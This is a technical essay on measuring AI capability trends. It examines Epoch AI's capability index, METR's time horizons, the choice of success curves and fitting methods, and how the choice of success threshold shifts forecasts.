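A single capability score makes sense only if systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI systems and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some of this agreement may arise because newer systems are better than old ones at almost everything, so it is weaker evidence that two systems released in the same month will rank in the same order on every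 benchmark.

The combined score predicts METR's horizons better than most single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their scores to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the AI systems for which they had both, and tested it on the others. The combined scores explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Some of those benchmarks, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, did worse than guessing the average horizon for every system.

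The method also makes systematic errors. Several Claude systems do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Gemini systems do better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate indices for software engineering and maths. In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* (2026), Barry summarises the result as Claude systems doing systematically better at software engineering than other language models. The software index is therefore a better basis for forecasts about programming, since the general one would understate how well Claude systems program.

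The choice of benchmarks effectively sets the weights in the general index, although nobody assigns them by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the answers would be the same. They also say that their collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning. Task families raise the same problem, but in this index each benchmark enters as a single overall score, whether it has 50 questions or 16,000.

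An analyst can avoid the splitting problem by fitting item response theory to individual questions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for an index of maths benchmarks. But without further weighting, the benchmarks with the most questions count the most. It would be better to base weights on the skills that questions require than on the benchmarks they came from. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method that examines benchmarks question by question to identify which capabilities they measure.

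New data can also change old ECI scores, because Epoch AI fits all systems and benchmarks together. A forecast based on the ECI should therefore give the date of the version it used. Scores for the newest systems are the most likely to change. They depend partly on the hardest benchmarks, whose difficulty is uncertain because few systems have done well on them.

### METR's composite index

METR now also has a composite index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues include in the November 2026 update. The update focuses on capabilities that matter for AI research and development, while the ECI covers a broader range.

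The main change is that METR no longer relies only on a measure expressed in human time. A time horizon requires a human completion time for every task, which is expensive to measure for long tasks and may be a poor measure of the difficulty of open-ended ones. A composite index can combine results without converting them into hours, but its units are less intuitive, and a target such as "one working month" has no direct equivalent on it.

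On METR's older tasks, replacing horizons with an index would have made little difference. Nguyen and Fithian estimated an ability score for each AI system on the 228-task suite and rescaled the scores to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled scores and the horizons shared 99.6% of their variation. So if the MCI shows a different trend from the old horizons, the new tasks are a more likely reason than the use of an index.

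### Removing one family or benchmark at a time

An analyst can check whether a result depends on a few tests by removing each task family or benchmark in turn and repeating the calculation. In the invented example, A has the highest mean across all three benchmarks. Without coding, its mean falls to 35%, below B's 50%. A stays first if maths or computer use is removed instead, so its lead depends on coding alone.

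Removing task families one at a time identifies the influential ones, although a group such as RE-Bench may have to be removed together, since the remaining tasks can hide the effect of losing one. METR's bootstrap also removes families, leaving out more than a third of them on average in each resample. But its confidence interval shows only how much the results vary, not which family is responsible, and it can't show what would happen if METR added a domain that the suite lacks.

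The check should cover the growth rate as well as the latest horizon. The public tasks mainly raised the horizon of Opus 4.6, one of the newest systems in Barry's comparison, so removing them also lowers the estimated growth rate. The evidence that progress has sped up also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI found evidence of a speed-up on three measures, including the ECI and METR's horizons, but not on an index built from the programming benchmark WeirdML.

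## Fitting success rate against task length

The choice of success curve changes the horizon only modestly for most AI systems METR has measured, but more for the strongest ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

### Maximum likelihood

METR chooses the horizon h and slope β that make the observed results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For each candidate curve, a computer adds up a score over all the tasks that an AI system attempted:

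score = Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

S is the share of attempts the system passed, p is the success rate the curve predicts for a task of that length, and w is the task's family weight. The score is always negative, and the best curve has the score closest to zero. The less probable a result was under the curve, the more it lowers the score. A failure lowers it by 0.7 points if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, 2.3 points if it predicted 90%, and 6.9 points if it predicted 99.9%.

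Confident predictions therefore lose many points when they are wrong. Suppose a system passes nine out of ten very short tasks. A curve that predicts 99.9% success on each task loses 6.9 points, almost all of them on the one failure. A curve that predicts 90% loses 3.3 points, so the ten results are 39 times as probable under the second curve.

The best-fitting logistic curve predicts an average success rate across the suite equal to the observed average. If something forces the slope to change, the curve tilts, but its average predicted success rate stays the same.

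### Why failures on easy tasks matter

AI systems occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few seconds. A logistic curve has a single slope parameter, so it can fit more of these failures only by becoming shallower everywhere.

A strong system passes most of the suite, so its curve tilts around a point well above 50% success. Suppose that point is 70% success on four-hour tasks:

- With a slope of 1, the 50% horizon is 9.3 hours and the 80% horizon is 2 hours 20 minutes.
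- With a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon is 16.4 hours and the 80% horizon is 1 hour 38 minutes.

The shallower curve has a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon. Results on very long tasks could rule it out, but METR's suite has few of them, and none over 30 hours.

In the March 2026 note for METR, Barry showed how much this matters for Opus 4.6 by counting every failure on a task under 15 minutes as a success. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. No other system's 50% horizon fell substantially. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that the slope of its curve rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. At a four-month doubling time, the drop in the 50% horizon would delay a forecast by a little under two months.

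In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa explains that a system's 80% horizon can similarly get shorter when the system improves on hard tasks, such as those it passes 20% of the time. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately.

A few long tasks can also distort the fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 traces this to the two-to-four-hour range, where the model failed all six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

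### METR's regularization error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software did not quite maximise the likelihood. It maximised this instead:

10 × score − β²

The second term is a regularization penalty, which analysts use to avoid fitting noise with extreme parameter values. This one penalized steep slopes, so every fitted curve was slightly shallower than the data supported.

The effect on the 50% horizon depended on how strong the system was. Strong systems' horizons lengthened, for the reason just given. A weak system fails most of the suite, so its curve tilts around a point below 50% success, and a shallower slope shortens its horizon. For example, if a system passes 30% of four-minute tasks, its 50% horizon is 1.7 minutes with a slope of 1 and 1 minute with a slope of 0.6. The horizons of systems in between barely changed. The 80% horizons were generally too short for systems of any strength.

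Correcting the mistake lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling. A 20% reduction delays a forecast date by five or six weeks at the faster pace. The correction also slows the trend slightly, because it changed older systems' 50% horizons less. If Opus 4.6 had lost the full 20% and GPT-4 nothing, the doubling time between them would have risen from 4.4 to 4.6 months.

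A year earlier, Kwa and colleagues at METR had varied the strength of the penalty and the family weights, and found that the trend hardly changed. But the best systems then had horizons of under two hours, much shorter than the longest tasks in the suite. The penalty began to matter as systems improved, so the 2025 check did not guarantee that the trend would still be robust to these choices in 2026. METR's code still contains the penalty, but with 100,000 in place of the 10, which makes it negligible.

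### Other curves

Barry refitted the results in eleven other ways. The table groups them by what they assume.

| Fit | What changes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic with a shared slope | All AI systems have the same slope, but each has its own horizon | Success falls off equally steeply for every system |
| Logistic with a reliability ceiling | Predicted success is multiplied by 0.995 | Every system fails at least one attempt in 200, however easy the task |
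| Beta-binomial with the same ceiling | Attempts at the same task share a success rate, which can differ from the curve's prediction | Some tasks are harder for a system than others of the same length |
| Cauchy | An S-curve that approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly | Surprising results are fairly common, even on very short or very long tasks |
| Weibull | A curve from survival analysis, with failure in place of death | The risk of failure follows a simple power of task length |
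| Least squares (logistic or Cauchy) | The best curve has the smallest squared errors | A confident mistake should not dominate the fit |
| Local regression or rolling average | The estimate at each length uses tasks of similar length | Success changes smoothly, but not necessarily downwards |
| Monotone spline or isotonic regression | Any curve that never rises | Longer tasks are never easier on average |

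The Cauchy and least-squares fits reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks in different ways. Where a standard logistic curve predicts a 0.1% chance of failure, the corresponding Cauchy curve predicts 4.6%, so a failure there is much less surprising. Least squares keeps the 0.1% prediction but limits the penalty for a wrong prediction. It penalizes a failure four times as heavily when the predicted chance of success was 99.9% as when it was 50%, compared with ten times under maximum likelihood.

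Repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result, and the beta-binomial fit accounts for this. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of attempts were all passes or all failures. If attempts were independent and success depended only on task length, the figure would be about 60%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

Isotonic regression averages neighbouring results that are out of order. If a system passes 90%, 70%, 80% and 40% of tasks in four groups of increasing length, the fitted values are 90%, 75%, 75% and 40%. The fitted curve is a staircase, and the 50% horizon can jump when a small change in the data moves a step.

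### What the Weibull curve can show

The Weibull curve has an attractive interpretation. It gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the risk of failure is the same for every minute of task length. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed this as a starting assumption. If κ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer.

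Hamilton (2026) fitted both the Weibull and logistic curves to METR's data. Each curve fitted better for seven AI systems. The two curves gave nearly equal horizons at success rates between 20% and 80%, but their horizons differed by a factor of ten or more close to 100%. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6–0.9 for the leading systems and 0.37 for people, and took this as a sign that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord accepted that the analysis was evidence against a constant risk of failure.

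κ can also be below 1 when the risk of failure per minute stays constant throughout each task, if some kinds of task are harder than others. Suppose success halves with every ten hours of length for half of all tasks, and with every 30 minutes for the other half. Overall success is then 73% on half-hour tasks, 59% on one-hour tasks, 47% on two-hour tasks and 38% on four-hour tasks. The decline slows because the harder kind soon contributes almost no successes.

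Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture like this can produce any Weibull curve with κ below 1. In a simulation with constant risk within each task, the fitted κ was 0.53. Zhao then used repeated attempts to separate differences in risk between tasks from changes in risk within a task. For five leading systems in METR's original data, and under assumptions that can't be checked against the data, the results were evidence against a risk that stays constant or falls throughout a task. But they could also mean that human time is an imprecise measure of difficulty, and on the newer suite they depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The Weibull curve describes success rates reasonably well, but that is no reason to expect AI systems to become more reliable late in a long task.

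### How far the horizons move

The table shows the results of four fits for Opus 4.6. All except the 12-hour result are approximations worked back from figures that Barry corrected for noise in the task lengths.

| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic with its own slope | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Logistic with a reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
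| Logistic with a shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes |

The shared slope makes the biggest difference here. It is about 0.84, steeper than the 0.6 METR gets when it fits Opus 4.6 separately. Barry found that the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable fits, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. If the doubling time is four months, that moves forecast dates by a little over two months at 50% and four months at 80%. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, but they stayed within METR's very wide confidence interval.

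The growth rate is less sensitive. Cutting the estimate by 30%, from 12 hours to 8.4, lengthens the doubling time since GPT-4 by only about 0.3 months.

### Which curve predicts best

Barry compared the curves by holding out one AI system's results on one task family at a time and testing how well each curve predicted them. The logistic fit with a shared slope did best on both squared error and likelihood. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits, but not isotonic regression, were roughly tied behind it.

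Barry reached the shared slope by asking what METR's penalty should have done. Pulling slopes towards zero makes little sense, but pulling them towards their average might reduce noise. The stronger Barry made that pull, the better the predictions became, until all the slopes were the same. This shows that METR has too few tasks to estimate each AI system's slope well. The true slopes may still differ, but ignoring any differences harms the predictions less than the noise in separate estimates does.

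Other systems' results on the hidden family could still have influenced the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian prevented this by dividing the 79 families into five groups and hiding each group from all systems at once. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures, all except the one that scores 50% horizons directly and weights every task equally. Nguyen and Fithian did better still by replacing the straight-line relationship between difficulty and log task length with a spline shared by all systems, but for the strongest systems the resulting curves are nearly the same as those from the shared-slope logistic.

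Once the shared slope is fixed, better results on any task can also only lengthen a system's horizon, whereas in separate fits they can sometimes shorten it.

*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) instead recommends isotonic regression. On 18 AI systems released between March 2023 and December 2025, isotonic regression had 8% less squared error on held-out data than METR's logistic curve (0.1115 against 0.1212). Measured by likelihood, the improvement was only 2%. Gulyas did not compare isotonic regression with a shared slope, and Opus 4.6 came out too late to be included.

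Gulyas used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and predicts each from the other four, but does not say whether the parts keep task families together. That could decide the winner. Suppose a system passes all eight two-hour tasks in one family and four of eight unrelated two-hour tasks. Results at other lengths lead a logistic curve to predict about 60% at two hours. A flexible curve follows the local average:

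- If the analyst hides two tasks from the family, the flexible curve sees 10 passes out of 14 and predicts 71%. The system passed the hidden tasks, so the flexible curve's squared error is 0.08 for each, against 0.16 for the logistic.
- If the analyst hides the whole family, the flexible curve sees 4 passes out of 8 and predicts 50%. Its squared error is 0.25, and the logistic curve's is still about 0.16.

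In the first test, the flexible curve benefits from six near-copies of the tasks it has to predict. The second test is the relevant one because forecasters want to know about unfamiliar tasks. Splitting attempts at the same task between the fitting and test data would leak even more information. The evidence currently favours the shared slope, and Gulyas has published the code, so anyone can repeat the comparison with whole families held out and a shared slope as the alternative.

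### Does the logistic curve create the exponential trend?

In December 2025, shash42 argued that exponential growth follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. As evidence, shash42 recovered the trend from each system's overall accuracy, without the results on individual tasks, by assuming a slope of 0.7 for every system.

The observation about accuracy is correct. When systems share a slope and are tested on the same tasks, average success determines the horizon exactly, because only one horizon makes the average predicted success equal the observed average. A system that failed the short tasks and passed the long ones could therefore get the same horizon as one that did the reverse. METR relied on the same relationship when comparing domains, assuming a slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length (0.87 on the scale used here).

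But a formula that converts accuracy into a horizon can't determine how fast accuracy rises. Going from one second to 16 hours takes about 16 doublings, so if METR's tasks were evenly spaced over that range on a logarithmic scale, each extra ten percentage points of accuracy would add about 1.6 doublings to the horizon. If accuracy rose ten points every six months, the horizon would double in just under four months, and if accuracy stopped rising, the horizon would stop too.

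A METR employee gave much the same explanation in a comment on the post, saying that the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and that scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. The employee also replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still got exponential growth, although some of the lines fitted very badly. Another reader used local regression to find the range of task lengths at which a 50% success rate was plausible. The ranges were wider than METR's, but the trend was similar. After seeing these results, shash42 moved towards the view that the logistic fit did not matter.

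Later work supports the reply. Gulyas found a doubling time of 130 days with isotonic regression and 121 days with METR's curve. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, the slower rate would delay a one-month horizon by about five weeks. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted all the systems together, let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Moss's fit was also logistic, so Gulyas's isotonic result is better evidence against the charge.

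shash42 also doubted that success declines steadily with the logarithm of task length once tasks take more than a minute. A reader checked by removing the shortest tasks. The slope barely changed, but task length explained only 51% of the variation in success rates, down from 83%. Some drop is normal when the range of lengths shrinks. It still means that length is a rougher guide to difficulty among the longer tasks, which now matter most.

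### Systems near the end of the suite

The shape of the curve, like noise in the task lengths, has little effect on a 50% horizon in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, because unexpected failures on shorter tasks and unexpected successes on longer ones roughly cancel out. When the horizon is near the top of that range, there are too few longer tasks for them to cancel out.

In a hypothetical suite, tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 16 hours. A system that passes half of them has a 50% horizon of 31 minutes, whether the slope is 1 or 0.6. A system that passes 85% has a horizon of 8.9 hours with a slope of 1 and 19.7 hours with a slope of 0.6, which is longer than any task in the suite.

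Flexible curves don't solve this problem, because they need data around the point where success drops to 50%. When Barry added noise to the task lengths, some of the local regressions for Opus 4.6 never fell to 50%, so they gave no 50% horizon. Kwa would prefer a monotone spline in principle, but says METR has too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. Held-out tests have the same limitation, since they can only score predictions on existing tasks.

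Fitting a shared slope helps because it uses data from weaker systems, whose success rates fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero across the tasks in the suite. The estimate for the strongest system then assumes that its success rate falls as steeply as theirs, and METR can check that only with more tasks that the strongest system fails.

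## Choosing the success threshold

METR publishes two horizons for each AI system, one at 50% success and one at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6 they are 12 hours and about 1 hour 10 minutes. Covering that gap takes more than three doublings, or 13 months at a four-month doubling time, so readers can misjudge a forecast by a year if they don't know which success threshold it uses. (The threshold is separate from the pass mark within a task, which decides whether a single attempt counts as a success.)

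### The horizon at any success rate

To get the task length for a chosen success rate, an analyst solves the equation of METR's success curve for t. With the sigmoid written out, the curve is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

This means that (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, so the horizon at success rate p is

**h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)**

At 50%, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80%, the bracket equals a quarter. Because a factor of four is two doublings, the 80% horizon is always 2 ÷ β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, where β is the slope. The difference is two doublings for a slope of 1 and 3.3 doublings for a slope of 0.6.

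If all AI systems share a slope, the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is the same for all of them. With Barry's shared slope of 0.84, each system's 80% horizon is 19% of its 50% horizon, or 2.4 doublings shorter. Both horizons therefore have the same doubling time, and switching from 50% to 80% delays the forecast date for any target by 2.4 doubling times. That is nine and a half months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 17 months if it doubles every seven.

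If each system has its own slope, the trends at 50% and 80% can diverge. They barely did in METR's original data, where Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers human completion times from AI systems' results instead of timing people, also found that 80% horizons doubled about every seven months. The best systems it covered had an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes, a third of their 50% horizon.

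Individual systems can depart from this pattern. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, released less than four months later, the 50% horizon on METR's original suite more than doubled, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A reader of *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculated that this was 10.6 times its 80% horizon, which implies an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes.

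It is unclear whether slopes are changing. The same reader found no consistent trend in the ratio before Opus 4.5. The post's author replied that slopes had been getting shallower, which would make 80% horizons grow more slowly than 50% ones, but agreed that the trend was noisy. Across all developers, the trend was statistically significant only when Opus 4.5 was included. A shared slope predicts held-out results better than separate slopes do, so much of the apparent divergence is probably noise.

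Extending the 50% and 80% trends separately over long periods is risky because the lines can cross. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits one line to the 50% horizons and another to the 80% horizons, and extends both to a working day, week, month and year. If both horizons started at Opus 4.6's levels, and the 80% horizon doubled every three months while the 50% horizon doubled every four, the lines would meet after 40 months. After that, the forecast would imply that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on longer tasks than those they complete half the time.

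Even with a shared slope, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is constant only if difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a horizon from three minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it passes through the two- to 30-minute range later. For a while, it can seem to grow faster because the 50% horizon has already passed that range.

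### Why the curve cannot give a 99% horizon

The two published horizons for Opus 4.6 determine its slope, β. The 50% horizon is 10.3 times the 80% horizon, and 4^(1/β) equals 10.3 when β is just under 0.6. With that slope, the formula gives a horizon for any other threshold. The last column starts from 8.4 hours, the horizon for Opus 4.6 under the shared slope.

| Success threshold | Opus 4.6, own slope (0.6) | Opus 4.6, shared slope (0.84) |
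|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 8.4 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 98% | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |

Taken literally, the bottom row means that a system that can do half of all 12-hour tasks fails more than 1% of tasks that take a person just over 20 seconds. That is hard to believe, because Kwa and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much weaker system released a year earlier, passed 100% of attempts, to the nearest percentage point, on the 66 tasks that take people one to 30 seconds.

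The 20-second figure mostly reflects the assumed shape of the curve, because a two-parameter curve can't fit its top to the easy tasks without changing elsewhere too. The two slopes in the table give 80% horizons that differ by a factor of 1.4 and 99% horizons that differ by a factor of more than six.

In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. That number is reasonable because a system that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. METR's entire suite has 228 tasks, while 300 for every doubling in length between one second and 16 hours would come to nearly 5,000. Running the same tasks more often would not help much, since the rare task that a system fails may not be among them.

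The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken or scored wrongly, even a perfect system would get only 98%, and Kwa points out that every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Current systems would fall below 99% on quite short tasks, and METR says short tasks are harder to design and to time people on.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. That may be right, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Kwa says the 80% figure is not a fully independent estimate. The 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought, to check whether the choice of 50% mattered.

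### Typical tasks and random tasks

An 80% horizon of one hour could mean that a system has an 80% chance of passing a one-hour task of typical difficulty, or that it passes 80% of attempts on one-hour tasks picked at random. The two meanings differ because some one-hour tasks are much harder for AI systems than others.

Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, and a system passes 97% of attempts on the easy kind, 80% on the typical kind and 35% on the hard kind. Its success rate on a random one-hour task is 71%. The hard tasks lower the average by more than the easy tasks raise it, because success on the easy ones can't go above 100%. The system would reach 80% on random tasks only if they were shorter than an hour. This gap between typical and random tasks disappears at a 50% threshold. If the system passed 50% of attempts on the typical kind, the same differences in difficulty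 would give 88% on the easy kind and 12% on the hard kind, and the average would also be 50%.

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimates that the 80% horizon is about ten or more times longer for a typical task than for a random one. In Moss's Bayesian fit, tasks of the same length varied so much in difficulty that one a standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for a typical task and 48 seconds for a random one, compared with METR's published figure of about 15 minutes.

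Moss argues that the random-task figure is the one that matters in practice, and that METR's horizons overstate what AI systems can do at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten. The effect on dates is smaller. If growth is exponential, Moss's average forecast for reaching a one-month horizon is September 2028 at 50% success, February 2029 at 80% on typical tasks, and October 2030 at 80% on random tasks. Moving from typical to random tasks therefore delays the forecast by 20 months. The delay is the same for a 125-year horizon, because the change lowers the horizon's level without affecting its growth rate.

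Two METR researchers, Kwa and Barry, replied in the comments. Kwa said that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. When METR fits a success curve, the data at one hour include every attempt at every one-hour task, whether the task is easy or hard for its length. METR has no estimate of how hard a typical one-hour task is, so it can't calculate a typical-task horizon. Barry agreed and added that the slope of METR's curve already reflects the differences between tasks.

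Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's horizons as typical-task horizons, but did not accept that they were random-task horizons either. Moss argued that random-task horizons require averaging explicitly over the possible difficulties, which METR doesn't do. METR's position is stronger. Moss's fit separates each task's difficulty from its length, so it has to average over difficulty afterwards. METR fits its curve to results that already mix easy and hard tasks, so the curve estimates the success rate on a random task of a given length, though its shape may be wrong. In the example, that rate is 71% at one hour.

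The estimates still differ widely. For one of the newest systems, probably Opus 4.5, Kwa compared METR's 80% horizon of 42 minutes with Moss's figures of about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones. Kwa expects the true horizon for random tasks to lie between METR's figure and Moss's figure for typical tasks, because errors in the task lengths make METR's curve too shallow.

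Barry had built a similar Bayesian model and also used the random-task definition, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. Barry thought the difference from Moss came from tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. Moss's fit treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the random-task horizon. Barry calculated horizons only from tasks with measured human times. That choice may itself have raised the results, since Barry's 50% horizons were often higher too, though most of the differences were within the margin of error.

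Moss found the explanation plausible and had already expected the gap to shrink in an analysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Because so few human times were public, Moss thought any estimate of 80% horizons would depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. Moss's random-task figure is about an eighth of METR's, and Barry's is about double METR's, so the highest figure is about 16 times the lowest. At a four-month doubling time, that difference equals about 16 months of progress, more than almost any other choice about the success curve can produce.

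The better of the two definitions for a user depends partly on what the user knows. A manager who only guesses that a job will take an hour faces both kinds of uncertainty, so they can reasonably use a horizon that includes errors in estimated lengths. Someone who has seen people do the job many times should prefer Barry's definition.

### Human reliability as the threshold

The threshold can also vary with task length, to match how often people succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that the success curve for METR's participants falls to 50% for 98-minute tasks and 22% for 16-hour tasks, and extending the curve gives about 3% for tasks of one working month. The post questions why an AI system should need 50% success on month-long tasks to count as human-level if people would succeed on about 3% of them.

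The proposed alternative is the task length at which the AI and human success curves cross, which is where

β(AI) × (log h(AI) − log t) = β(human) × (log h(human) − log t)

which gives

log t = (β(AI) × log h(AI) − β(human) × log h(human)) ÷ (β(AI) − β(human))

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 for humans. But its success rate fell faster as tasks got longer, so people did better on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. If this task length, the human-relative horizon, kept doubling every 1.9 months, it would reach a working month in December 2026. The 50% horizon would reach a working month in November 2030 if it kept doubling every 6.8 months.

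The four-year difference comes largely from the formula's denominator, which approaches zero as an AI system's slope approaches the human slope. The human slope is 0.55 on the scale used here. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of 0.84 and a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes. Opus 4.5 had a slope of about 0.58, and its curve crossed the human curve at 845,000 years. With a slope of 0.62 and the same 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 would have crossed at about two years. METR can't estimate a single system's slope nearly precisely enough to distinguish 0.58 from 0.62.

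On this measure, a huge or infinite horizon means only that a system is at least as reliable as METR's participants at every task length, which is possible. But because the horizon can jump to infinity when two slopes become equal, it has no stable doubling time. Comparing its growth with that of the 50% horizon is therefore a poor way to judge how fast AI systems are improving.

A more basic problem is that the measure can improve when a system gets worse at easy tasks. A strong system that fails more of them gets a shallower curve, which brings its slope closer to the human one, so the two curves cross at a longer task length. Opus 4.5's fitted curve put it slightly below earlier systems on short tasks, and one commenter suspected that its enormous horizon came from surprising failures on tasks well below that length.

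The human curve is uncertain too. If people with better incentives would succeed on half of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 35.9 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's would be 39.4 minutes, which reverses their order.

The idea behind the proposal still has merit, since a forecast of human-level AI needs a measure of human reliability. Analysts can compare human and AI reliability without a crossing point by reporting both success rates at a few task lengths within the suite. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR also tried accounting for human failures in the task lengths. It counted a task as longer if people often failed it, and kept the threshold at 50%.

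### Matching the threshold to the question

A 50% threshold has the strongest statistical justification for tracking growth. An attempt gives the most information about where a success curve lies when success and failure are equally likely. By the usual measure of statistical information, p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, an attempt with a 99% chance provides about one twenty-fifth as much information as an attempt with a 50% chance. The distinction between typical and random tasks also has little effect at 50%.

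That advantage depends on having enough tasks around the 50% horizon, and METR's older suite no longer has enough for the strongest systems. With the shared slope, a system whose 50% horizon is 16 hours, METR's limit for reliable measurement, has an 80% horizon of about three hours, well within the range of task lengths. Tracking both thresholds can show whether an apparent jump is confined to the poorly measured end of the curve.

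A forecast also has to be checked at the success threshold it was made for. When GPT-5's results came out, a commenter compared its 25-minute horizon at 80% success with the superexponential curve from *AI 2027*, which showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of the forecast. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so someone who mixed up the thresholds would have thought the curve was on schedule.

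For delegating work, the right threshold depends on how easy failures are to catch. Kwa and colleagues report that when METR tested AI systems on real fixes to its own code, the code's maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to score an attempt. If a maintainer would need 20 minutes to make a fix, and checking is the only time spent on delegating it, then delegating saves time on average whenever the success rate is above 17.5%. If nobody can check the result, and the harm from a failure is 49 times the benefit of a success, the system has to succeed more than 98% of the time. Kwa says that some work that is hard to verify and where reliability is critical requires a success rate of 98% or more.

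Jobs made of many tasks also require a high success rate on each task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses the chance that k independent attempts all succeed, which is p^k if each attempt succeeds with probability p. A system with an 80% chance of completing each task has an 11% chance of completing ten in a row. To have an 80% chance of completing all ten, it needs a success rate of about 98% on each.

But attempts at the same task are far from independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the horizon for passing the same task four times out of four was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the shared slope would make the four-out-of-four horizon about seven times shorter. A company with a repetitive job therefore learns more by testing the system on that job than from any published horizon.

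Even at the right threshold, a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into less human work. Kwa expects a system that needs help half as often to fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more work to fix.

An 80% success threshold can be much too strict for assessing danger. An attacker who can try repeatedly without being caught needs only one success. With a 5% chance per attempt, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a system with a one-month horizon at only 50% reliability could do catastrophic harm. If horizons double every four months, a safety plan triggered by a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would take effect more than nine months later than one triggered by the same horizon at 50%.

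The calculation for repeated attempts also has to account for whether attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If a system with a 5% success rate always passes one task in 20 and always fails the other 19, retrying a failed task 50 times doesn't help, although an attacker could look for a different target. A higher threshold is appropriate for some attacks that allow only one attempt because a failure would alert the defenders.

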